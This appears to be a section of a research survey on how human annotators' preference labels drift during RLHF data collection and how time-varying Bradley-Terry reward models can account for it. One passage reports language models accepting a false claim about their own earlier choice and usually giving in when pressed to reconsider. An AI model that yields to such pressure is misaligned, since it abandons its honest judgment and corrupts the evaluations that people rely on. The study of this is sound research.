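Ratings of translations showed the opposite pattern. Workers judged translations in sets of 100, using a 100-point slider to rate how well each one preserved the meaning of a text. Mathur and colleagues standardized each worker's scores by subtracting the worker's average and dividing by the standard deviation. Among the most reliable workers, β₁ was +0.030, so a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations. Among workers whose data had failed quality checks, β₁ was +0.192.

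The effect weakened as reliable workers progressed through a set. Their β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people rely on the previous score until they have learned to use the scale. This practice effect conflicts with the idea that labels simply get worse with time. The rejected workers did not show this improvement.

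These coefficients may be too low. The translation data had no expert scores, so the regression uses the average score of at least 15 reliable workers as the true quality. But all the workers rated a given set in the same order, so that average includes any shared influence of the previous translation, which the regression then counts as quality.

The shared order also makes averaging workers' scores less effective. Using one worker's score per translation, Mathur and colleagues found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. Averaging five workers' scores reduced the difference to 0.14, and averaging fifteen reduced it only to 0.12. All fifteen had just read the same good or bad translation, so they erred in the same direction. If each had followed a different random order, their errors would have been largely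 independent, and averaging fifteen scores would have cut the typical error to about a quarter of a single worker's.

Mathur and colleagues don't expect this to distort comparisons between whole translation systems, because each system's output follows good and bad translations about equally often. They add that someone could deliberately lower a system's score by always placing its output after a bad translation. They also warn against training automatic metrics on the scores of individual translations, which remain biased. Like these metrics, a reward model learns from individual items.

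A third kind of task, rating the emotions in news headlines, showed no reliable effect. Workers rated six emotions and the overall tone of each headline, so six other ratings separated one judgment of anger from the next. Mathur and colleagues think this spacing may have weakened the carry-over, although the dataset may have been too small to reveal it.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to preference labels, partly because a shift that raises or lowers both responses equally cancels out in a comparison. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) tested for one order effect in comparisons. Students viewed and rated a series of projects, then compared projects. Among projects that a student had rated equally, the order in which the student first saw them had no significant effect on which ones won (p = 0.91). The test doesn't show whether one comparison influenced the next.

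### Labels from early and late in a session

A carry-over effect from one item to the next can fade while a slower change in annotators' judgments continues. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) looked for such a change in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, where 908 Americans judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The researchers divided 3,000 tweets into batches of 50 and gave each batch to 15 people, producing 44,550 annotations. People applied both labels less often as they worked through a batch. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language.

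This looks like preference drift, but the order of the tweets could also explain it. The researchers put the tweets in each batch in random order, then showed that same order to all 15 people, so only 60 different tweets appeared in fiftieth place across the whole study. If the tweets near the end happened to be milder, the labels would become rarer even if no annotator changed. Beck and colleagues also checked the result while controlling for differences between batches, but this doesn't correct for milder tweets coming late within a batch. They acknowledge that a failure of randomization could have caused the decline.

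Chance could produce such an imbalance more easily than their significance tests suggest. The standard errors they report are about right for 44,550 independent labels, but the 15 labels on a tweet all depend heavily on what it says. If any two labels on the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large. The decline in offensive language would still be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, but the decline in hate speech would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is not significant by the usual standard.

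A different comparison within the same data provides better evidence. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of the task. In one version, people judged all 50 tweets for hate speech and then judged them again for offensive language. Another version reversed the order. People applied the offensive label to 59.0% of tweets when that round came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Both groups judged the same tweets, so milder tweets can't explain the differences.

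Fatigue might explain these declines, and Beck and colleagues consider fatigue or boredom the most likely cause of the decline within batches. But tired annotators can't simply have clicked at random, because that would have pushed both rates toward 50% and made the hate speech label more common. Instead, both labels became rarer. Annotators may have fallen back on "no" as the easy answer or become harder to offend. Those in the second round had also read every tweet before and had just answered a related question about it, and either could have changed their answers.

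In a May 2026 study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues followed a much smaller group for longer. Three students classified the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about two months. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. They also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. But agreement didn't track speed. It was steady between the first two batches, when the students sped up most, and dropped most after their speed had leveled off.

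Abdulmumin and colleagues also found that the students gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches, which they interpret as a sign of labeling on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, because a careful annotator who saw the tweets in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels, given the mix of labels in the finished dataset. A batch with fewer positive tweets would produce longer runs.

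The strongest predictor of agreement was how close in time the students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 98 on tweets that all three labeled within a minute of one another and 65 on tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. Labels in later batches were more spread out in time, probably because of exams and deadlines. If each student's standards changed from day to day, labels made at the same time would agree better, although it isn't obvious why three people's standards would change together. The same pattern would appear if the students worked side by side and discussed the tweets.

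### Months of steady work

Studies of annotation quality over much longer periods find little decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analyzed about nine million annotations that crowd workers produced over three to nine months. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked whether other people's questions and answers were correct. The most active 1% spent the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days on image descriptions alone.

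Hata and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by whether a majority of other workers agreed. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy hardly changed between the start and end of their work:

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

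Practice made workers faster. The average time for one check fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, with no loss of accuracy. But their writing became somewhat more repetitive. The share of distinct two-word sequences in consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for image descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. A few workers eventually submitted nearly the same generic sentences for every image. The sentences were true, so the change didn't show up in the accuracy figures.

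The researchers then tested whether workers do only the minimum needed to get paid. They assigned 1,134 workers a minimum score of either 70% or 96% on questions with known answers. Accuracy was about 94% in both groups. Most workers who could see their score and fell below the 96% minimum quit instead of trying harder.

Accuracy can stay steady despite fatigue partly because tired workers quit. Crowd workers can stop whenever they are tired or bored, so fewer of their labels come from exhausted people than in a fixed shift. Hata and colleagues suggest that voluntary breaks may have the same effect, but they also cite research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed and performed worse after a break. Neither finding shows whether people apply their original standards again after a break.

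### Steady quality with moving standards

Accuracy in these studies means agreement with other people or with a known answer. An annotator's standards can shift a lot without affecting it, as long as other annotators' standards shift too. Suppose two annotators compare thorough answers with concise ones. Each chooses the thorough answer 80% of the time in the first week, but only 20% of the time by the fourth, after reading hundreds of long answers. They agree with each other on 68% of pairs in both weeks, so monitoring agreement would not reveal the change. The reward gap between thorough and concise answers, however, has gone from 1.39 to −1.39. A reward model trained equally on both weeks would give both kinds of answer the same reward.

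Fatigue can reduce agreement between annotators even when their preferences stay the same. In the Bradley-Terry model, a tired annotator who pays less attention has a lower reliability parameter β. If β falls from 1 to 0.5, a response that won 70% of the time now wins 60%, and two such annotators agree on 52% of these comparisons instead of 58%. Labels from tired annotators therefore make the gap between two responses look smaller, but they don't reverse it unless the annotators also start to rely on a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer.

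Attention checks, like agreement, do not detect changes in an annotator's preferences. In RSI Arena, voters passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic, and Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers. These precautions remove careless votes, but someone whose taste has changed will still reject an off-topic answer.

The workers on the image tasks are unlikely to have shifted together. Six months after the original work, Hata and colleagues sent 15,000 descriptions and answers to new workers, whose majority decisions matched the original ones 99.3% of the time. If the original workers had drifted together, the new workers should have disagreed with them more often. But these tasks involved factual judgments, such as whether a dog is catching a frisbee, and a preference for short answers might well depend on how many long ones an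 annotator has already read.

### Fatigue in preference comparisons

Few researchers have measured fatigue in people comparing language model responses. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, did so with fifteen professional annotators in three groups of five. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour in the group that made binary choices, by 0.06 in the group that used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 in the group that used sliders to express support, opposition and hesitation. Du doesn't explain how the study measured quality, and with five people per group, one or two individuals could account for the differences.

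Other studies compare formats, mostly for judging images. For *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people made 42,235 comparisons between images in five two-week batches. Judging six criteria at once tired them, so the researchers showed three at a time. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparing abstract paintings took people 14 seconds on average, while rating them took 25. For representational paintings, the times were 8 and 29 seconds. The researchers infer that comparisons are less tiring, but the timings come from only five people.

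These results suggest that the format of the question affects how quickly annotators tire, but they don't show whether annotators' preferences change as they work. Du came closest to testing this by having annotators repeat 10% of their examples after a week. Those who made binary choices agreed with themselves 73% of the time, a rate similar to those in other repeat studies. Du doesn't report the direction of the switches, so the changed answers could reflect drift or noise.

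## How exposure and choosing can change preferences

Fatigue and inexperience with a rating scale can affect an annotator's labels without changing what they value in a response. If what they value also changes, for example from thoroughness to concision, they won't go back to their earlier labels even when they are rested and careful.

To see why this matters more, suppose an annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its qualities:

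r(a) = w₁ × accuracy(a) + w₂ × brevity(a) + w₃ × warmth(a).

A change in the weights an annotator gives to different qualities can reverse the reward gap between two responses, which inattention alone doesn't do. Suppose response a's reward is 0.85 higher than b's because a is more accurate, so the annotator picks a 70% of the time. If the annotator then starts to care about brevity, and b's shorter text adds 1.5 to its reward, the gap becomes −0.65 and the annotator picks a only 34% of the time.

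Researchers have proposed several ways labeling could change the weights. Annotators might grow fond of a familiar style, revise their criteria as they grade, come to like what they have already chosen, or respond to the emotional strain of the work.

### Familiarity

People often come to like things simply because they have encountered them before. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, and Robert Zajonc's classic work on it dates from 1968. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (*Does choice change preferences?*, 2021) describe the effect as robust across many domains.

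An annotator who reads hundreds of answers from one chatbot gets used to its bulleted lists and polite openings. If the annotator also comes to like that style, a new version with a different style starts at a disadvantage.

However, annotators have usually seen neither of the two responses before, so familiarity can only affect their preferences through something the responses share with earlier ones, such as style. When both responses come from the same model, they mostly have the same style, so the extra liking for that style cancels out of the reward gap. The effect should therefore matter most when the responses come from different models, but its direction is uncertain because people can also tire of a style.

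Alós-Ferrer and Granic's experiment, though designed for a different question, includes a small test of familiarity. People saw a set of gambles once, then chose between each of them and a new gamble. They picked the familiar gambles about as often as a separate baseline group did, so seeing a gamble once before seems to have made little difference. But gambles have stated odds and prizes, so choosing between them depends less on liking than choosing between writing styles does.

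### Criteria that change during grading

Annotators may not know exactly what they want until they have seen some examples. Shankar and colleagues (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) saw this in nine practitioners who had built products on language models. A language model had picked out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence describing each entity. The participants had up to 40 minutes to create automatic checks for this output, thinking aloud as they worked. They graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the software selected the checks that best matched their grades.

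Grading led participants to change their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for instance, first required every entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most entities. Another participant was unsure whether the model was allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

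A change like this can alter which output an annotator prefers. If one output has three proper nouns out of three and another has two out of three, an annotator using the strict rule would prefer the first. Under the relaxed rule both pass, so the annotator has to choose on some other basis. The same annotator could label the pair carefully before and after the change and still give different answers.

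Checking labels for contradictions would miss some of this drift. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. An annotator who does this will give labels that match their old ones even after their opinion has changed.

Shankar and colleagues did not measure how many grades would have changed. Their participants also wrote their own criteria for grading single outputs, while preference annotators usually compare two responses using written guidelines. Those guidelines should limit the drift, but they rarely specify how much each criterion counts.

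Domain experts behaved similarly in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024). They wrote criteria from their own knowledge, then adapted and expanded them after seeing outputs. The researchers wonder whether these changes reflect genuine criteria drift or a reaction to the particular outputs the experts saw.

If any reasonable set of outputs would lead the experts to the same revised criteria, the labels used to train the reward model should stabilize as the experts gain experience. But if the criteria depend on the particular outputs, two annotators who start with different batches can end up with different standards, and more labeling won't remove the difference. In either case, the revised criteria may or may not be better than the original ones.

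### Coming to like what one chose

Every preference label is a choice, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. The classic evidence is the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. In a typical version, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. On average, the chosen item rises and the rejected one falls. Researchers add the two movements together:

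spread = places the chosen item rises + places the rejected item falls.

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. Giving up the good points of the rejected item is uncomfortable, so people come to like it less and the chosen item more.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people rank print A two places above print B. This is accurate for 75 of them, but the other 25 ranked carelessly and actually prefer B by two places. Everyone then chooses the print they prefer and ranks the set again without error. The 75 choose A and repeat their ranking, so their spread is 0. The 25 choose B, which moves from two places below A to two places above it, so their spread is 4. The average spread is 1, even though all 100 people had stable preferences.

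Chen and Risen also tried to prove this in general, assuming that rankings and choices both partly reflect preferences and that rankings contain some error. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although a version holds in a particular case. One doubtful step in the proof is that the average distance between the two items stays the same in the second ranking. In the example above, it falls from two places to one because part of the original distance was error. But the example still produces a positive spread, so the classic result can't establish that choosing changed anyone's preferences.

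In Chen and Risen's study, participants ranked 15 art prints and chose between the ones they had placed seventh and ninth. To measure the size of the problem, Chen and Risen had some participants choose only after a second ranking, when the choice could no longer influence it.

| Experiment | Spread, choice before second ranking | Spread, choice after second ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
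| 80 people, who would receive one of their 12 choices | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 (p > 0.5) |
| 100 people, who expected to receive the print they chose | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 (p = 0.06) |

About 80% of the spread in the first experiment, and about half in the second, appeared without any influence from the choice. Choosing may have caused the rest, but it could also be due to chance.

Anyone who searches preference data for effects of history could make the same mistake. Suppose annotators have different tastes, responses a, b and c are equally popular overall, and some annotators who have just chosen a over b now compare b with c. Three orders of preference put a above b: abc, acb and cab. In two of the three, c is also above b, so these annotators will choose c about two-thirds of the time. This could look as if rejecting b had made them like it less. Chen and Risen made this argument about an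 experiment in which four-year-olds chose an item they had just rejected only 37% of the time. The original researchers had compared this with 50%, but the right benchmark was closer to 33%.

### Experiments that avoid the problem

Later researchers answered Chen and Risen by designing experiments in which people's choices could not reveal existing preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot and colleagues (2010) asked people to rate vacation destinations before and after a blind choice between them. Ratings changed when people made the blind choice themselves, but not when a computer chose for them. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study of ordinary choices between similar destinations, in which the change was still present three years later.

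In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked 40 people to pick the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only a third of these swaps, even counting swaps they said afterwards had seemed odd. Failing to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

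The participants then chose again from all the pairs, this time without any swaps. They picked the same face as before 93.3% of the time when the experimenter had not swapped the pair, and 56.6% of the time when she had. Because the experimenters assigned the swaps at random, existing preferences can't explain this difference. The swaps changed what people chose, but the cause may have been either believing they had chosen the other face or the effort of explaining why they liked it.

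Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 free-choice studies (2,191 participants in total) that corrected for the artifact. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that selective publication explained it. This is good evidence that choosing can change preferences.

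Choosing doesn't always change preferences. In the gambling experiment, Alós-Ferrer and Granic first gave people eight easy choices between a target gamble and another that was plainly better or plainly worse. Almost everyone took the better one, so the researchers could decide at random who would choose the targets and who would reject them. People then chose between each target and a new gamble, with real money at stake. Those who had chosen the targets earlier picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. The researchers registered their plan in advance and analyzed data from 586 people.

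The easy first choices may explain the difference. People give up nothing attractive when they reject a plainly worse gamble, so they have little discomfort to resolve. The value of a face or a vacation destination is also less exact than that of a gamble, which leaves more room for opinions to change. In both respects, preference labeling resembles the studies that found an effect, since annotators often trade one quality against another and "better" has no exact definition. But annotators seldom see the same response again. Their choices would affect later labels only if choosing one formal answer, for example, made them like formal answers more in general, and none of these experiments tested that.

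If choosing an answer did make annotators prefer that kind of answer, they would look more consistent. Suppose an annotator has no preference between formal and chatty answers and picks a formal one by chance. If this choice adds 0.4 to the reward of formal answers, the annotator will pick them about 60% of the time in the next such comparison, and more often still if further choices add to the effect. A repeat test would then show a steady preference that started with a random choice. These chance preferences might balance out across many annotators, but they could remain in a dataset that relies heavily on a few people.

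### Secretly swapped labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness in the kind of comparison used for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, participants saw a new page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

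Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus. The page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet instead, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu used language models to classify the justifications, then checked the results by hand:

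| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matches the response the person originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Many people who did not report a swap were therefore still describing their original choice. Some had also noticed more than they said. Nine participants reported none of their swaps at the time but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

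The experiment recorded each label when the participant chose, before any swap. The swap would corrupt a dataset only if the platform replaced the recorded label with the response on the justification page, which ordinary labeling doesn't do. Wu takes the result as a sign that preference labels are unstable, and writes that people who notice a swap without objecting produce the same corrupted training signal as people who don't notice. But an undetected swap shows that someone didn't remember their choice well, trusted the page or didn't bother to object. They might still make the same choice if asked again.

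The face experiment shows that people can miss most swaps and still choose consistently. Participants missed two-thirds of the swaps, yet they repeated 93.3% of their choices on pairs that the experimenter had not swapped. That rate may be inflated, since they chose again in the same session and could remember some answers. The inconsistency in that experiment came largely from the swaps. Wu did not ask people to choose a second time, and lists the stability of repeated choices as a topic for future work.

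Wu also reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. This figure compares different people, so we can't tell from it whether any of them changed their minds. Two independent annotators with perfectly stable preferences would agree at about this rate if each picked the better response about 67% of the time.

Replacing people with language models doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu told fifteen models, all now fairly old, that they had picked the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake while their original reasoning was in view. But some accepted the false claim much more often when they had given only a choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter urged the models to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time.

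### Flipped labels and the reward model

To test how much unstable labels would matter, Wu flipped a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models on the result. The main measure was the reward margin, which is the average score of the preferred responses minus that of the rejected ones on test pairs with unaltered labels. According to a fitted curve, the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were flipped for a model with 2 billion.

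Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, changed much less. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who monitored only accuracy could miss a large drop in margin.

The Bradley-Terry model explains much of this. If annotators choose a response with probability p and a share s of the labels flips at random, the probability in the data becomes

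p′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5).

As long as s is below 50%, the better response still gets most of the labels, so a model with enough data can rank the pair correctly. But the reward gap it learns between the two responses shrinks. The gap halves when about 24% of labels flip for a pair that splits 70–30, and when about 19% flip for a pair that splits 90–10. Both percentages fall between Wu's two results.

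Flipping labels also made the reward models select worse responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, took the one each reward model scored highest, and rescored it with the model trained on unaltered labels. The improvement over a random pick shrank as more labels were flipped, and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The models trained on flipped labels still gave their own selections higher scores when there were more responses to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of 8, whatever the scores measure.

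We can't use the swap experiment to place real annotators on this curve, because the curve depends on the share of wrong labels, and 91% is the rate at which people missed a manipulation. Random flips are also a poor model of a change in values, which would affect some kinds of comparison much more than others. Wu's targeted tests are closer to such a change. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of training pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model's rankings changed on about 40% of test pairs, compared with only 23% when Wu flipped the 30% with the largest margins. If preferences mostly shift on close calls, the harm could be greater than the number of changed labels suggests.

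### Moving labels on purpose

Developers can also deliberately influence how people label. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could lead people to follow a preference model the developer picked in advance. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, then compared short paths through the grid.

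There are at least two sensible ways to compare such paths. One is to add up the points earned along each path, which the researchers call its partial return. Another is to measure how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions, which they call its regret. A path that collects a few coins while moving away from the destination can have a higher partial return than another path but also a higher regret.

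The researchers tried to push people toward each standard in several ways, and compared their labels with those of a control group:

| Intervention | People per group | Moved labels toward points? | Moved labels toward good decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant figure beside each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to work out the figure | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people in one game, then collect labels in another | 10 | Yes | No |
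| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

In the wording experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small and sometimes unintended. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to promote a third standard significantly shifted people toward judging the decision-making instead.

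Training people to use the decision standard in one game did not carry over when they were tested in another, perhaps because working out the standard was tiring. In most of the experiments, labels collected after an intervention produced a better reward function than the control group's labels. One exception was training people to add up points, which led to a worse reward function when the labels came from the game they had trained in.

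The interventions that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested changed how participants turned scoring rules into choices. The rules stayed the same, and the interventions were not meant to change what people valued. So if labels shift after a developer rewrites the guidelines, the annotators' values may not have changed. These experiments involved paths in a game, so the size of the effect on comparisons of text is unknown.

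### Emotional state

Annotators sometimes read about abuse, violence and suicide for hours. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained distress makes annotators favor responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over responses that move on to practical advice. They have not yet collected data to test this hypothesis.

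Their model is simple. Suppose annotators normally choose the more comforting of two responses with probability p₀, and distress raises this probability by δ. If a share f of the labels comes from distressed annotators, the average probability is

p̄ = p₀ + fδ.

If 20% of the labels come from distressed annotators and distress adds 15 percentage points to the chance of choosing the comforting response, an even split becomes 53–47. This gives the comforting response a reward advantage of about 0.12. Reinforcement learning can enlarge the effect. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the comforting response becomes e^(0.12 / 0.1), or about 3.3, times as likely relative to the other response as it would have been with an even split.

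Hiring more annotators under the same conditions doesn't remove the bias, because the average shift fδ stays the same. It may also add little information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels within a group, provide only as much information as 48 independent annotators. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

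The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

- Annotators prefer validating responses more strongly the longer they have worked with distressing content.
- Trained models show the comforting style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of annotators, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
- On distressing prompts, affected models offer more validation for each piece of redirection or advice.
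- On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often and refuse less.

Only the first prediction is about annotators changing, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Even with those records, a controlled experiment would be more convincing, because annotators who have worked longer may also have received different prompts or newer guidelines. The other four predictions are about finished models, whose style has many possible causes, such as a company wanting its chatbot to sound warm.

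Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study with 200 prompts and three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, to test only whether they can measure the comforting style reliably. The pilot couldn't test the effect of distress on annotators, because GPT-4o, another language model, rated the newly generated comparisons in Tulu 3's preference data.

Evidence from related work suggests that psychological strain could change annotators' choices. Content moderators and safety labelers have reported severe strain, and some companies may assign the same people to preference labeling. Psychologists have also found that people use their current feelings as information when they judge other things. But there is little direct evidence about strain among people who compare chatbot responses, and none yet that it changes their choices.

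### How close the evidence comes to preference labeling

Nobody has yet shown that any of these four mechanisms changes what annotators value while they compare chatbot responses. The closest evidence is for criteria drift, because Shankar and colleagues watched people revise their standards while grading a language model's output. But those people graded outputs one at a time instead of comparing them, and the researchers didn't count how many judgments the revisions would have changed.

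The evidence that choosing changes preferences is statistically much stronger, but it comes from studies in which people judged art prints, faces and vacation destinations more than once. Wu used real preference comparisons and measured whether people noticed a swap, but did not check whether the swap affected their later choices. The evidence that familiarity changes preferences also comes from other settings. The argument that emotional state changes them combines findings from other kinds of work with a model whose key quantities are unknown.

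## Reward models that vary with time

A standard reward model gives each response a single score, even if annotators' preferences change during labeling. That score represents preferences from different dates, but it isn't their average.

### What a static model learns from drifting labels

Suppose annotators compare responses a and b throughout a project. For the first 30% of the labels, the reward gap (a minus b) is +3, so they choose a 95.3% of the time. For the remaining 70%, the gap is −1, and they choose a 26.9% of the time. The average gap is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.2, which favors a. But a's share of all the labels is 0.3 × 95.3% + 0.7 × 26.9% = 47.4%. A static Bradley-Terry model fit to these labels gives a gap of ln(0.474 / 0.526), or about −0.10, so it ranks b first.

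It also describes neither period well. It predicts a nearly even split between a and b, but the early annotators nearly all chose a and the later ones favored b by almost three to one. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make the estimate of −0.10 more precise.

The fitted gap differs from the average gap because a label shows which response won but not by how much. If the early gap were +6 instead of +3, the average gap would rise from 0.2 to 1.1. But annotators already choose response a almost every time when the gap is +3, so its share of all labels would rise only from 47.4% to 48.8%, and the static model would still rank response b first.

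Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model hidden context. The date of labeling is one of their examples. They prove that a static Bradley-Terry model combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of a = the average, over the other responses, of the probability that annotators choose a.

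If annotators compare every pair equally often and the data are unlimited, the static model ranks responses by their Borda counts. With only two responses, each one's Borda count is the share of labels it wins.

When there are more than two responses, the ranking of a and b can depend on the others in the dataset. For example, a third response c might have a reward halfway between those of a and b in the early period and 5 below a's in the later one. Over the whole project, a would then beat c 94% of the time and b would beat c 75% of the time. This makes the Borda counts 71% for a and 64% for b. The static model therefore ranks a first, even though the labels comparing a and b haven't changed and b still wins most of their direct comparisons.

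Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the static model still ranks responses by their average reward if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response's reward, independently. Drift is unlikely to meet this condition. For example, an annotator who comes to value brevity raises the reward of all short responses together. In general, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone while the context stays hidden, which is a good reason to record dates.

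If labels have no dates, developers can still look for signs that the data is missing something that affects preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number, then calculated how much of the variation in reward the text explained. In one version of the method, this was 89% for labels on helpfulness and 77% for labels on harmlessness, but only 53% when they mixed the two sets. Mixing labels from two periods with conflicting standards might produce a similar drop, but developers couldn't tell from the drop alone whether the date, the annotators or the instructions caused it.

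### Letting rewards change

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model gives each response a reward that depends on the time t:

P(a chosen over b at time t) = σ(r_t(a) − r_t(b)).

Most work on the dynamic Bradley-Terry model comes from sports, where teams get better and worse. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2023) traces the model to Fahrmeir and Tutz's 1994 analysis of sports competitions.

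If rewards could change arbitrarily over time, each date would need its own complete dataset. A single day may provide only one comparison of a given response, so every practical method also uses labels from other dates, which requires some assumption about how preferences drift.

| Method | How it uses labels from other dates | What it assumes about drift |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoothing | Labels close to the date of interest, before or after it, count most | Preferences change gradually, at a limited speed |
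| State-space model | Each new label adjusts a running estimate | Preferences take random steps of a typical size |
| Sliding window | The latest labels count equally and the rest don't count | Preferences barely change within the window |
| Discounting | A label's weight shrinks by a constant factor with each time step | Older labels become less relevant at a steady rate |
| Change-point detection | Labels count equally between one change and the next | Preferences stay constant, then jump |

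*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses kernel smoothing to estimate rewards on a given date. It weights every comparison by how close it is to that date, adds up the weighted wins, and fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the totals. Repeating this for other dates shows how each reward changes over time. An item that nobody compared one week can still get a score for that week, because the comparisons have to connect all the items only after this weighting.

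The bandwidth is how far the weights reach. A wide bandwidth averages out more noise but blurs real changes. With the best bandwidth and n comparisons spread evenly over pairs and dates, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for the static model, so halving the error takes about 8 times as much data instead of 4.

Borrowing data from nearby times is safer if preferences change more smoothly. Tian and colleagues assume that rewards change without jumps or sudden bends. Their error shrinks as n^(−2/5), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as much data. New guidelines that change everyone's labels overnight would violate both sets of assumptions.

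State-space models handle old evidence differently. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* points out that the static model's uncertainty about each player's skill shrinks almost to zero as results accumulate, which is unrealistic if skill changes.

The 2023 paper therefore favors models in which skill varies over time. In the simplest version, each skill changes by a small random amount between dates. This adds uncertainty before every new result, so recent results can always move the estimate. *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (2019) describes the Glicko rating system as an approximation to such a model. The 2019 paper replaces the random changes with a more flexible family of curves, which could also include repeating patterns.

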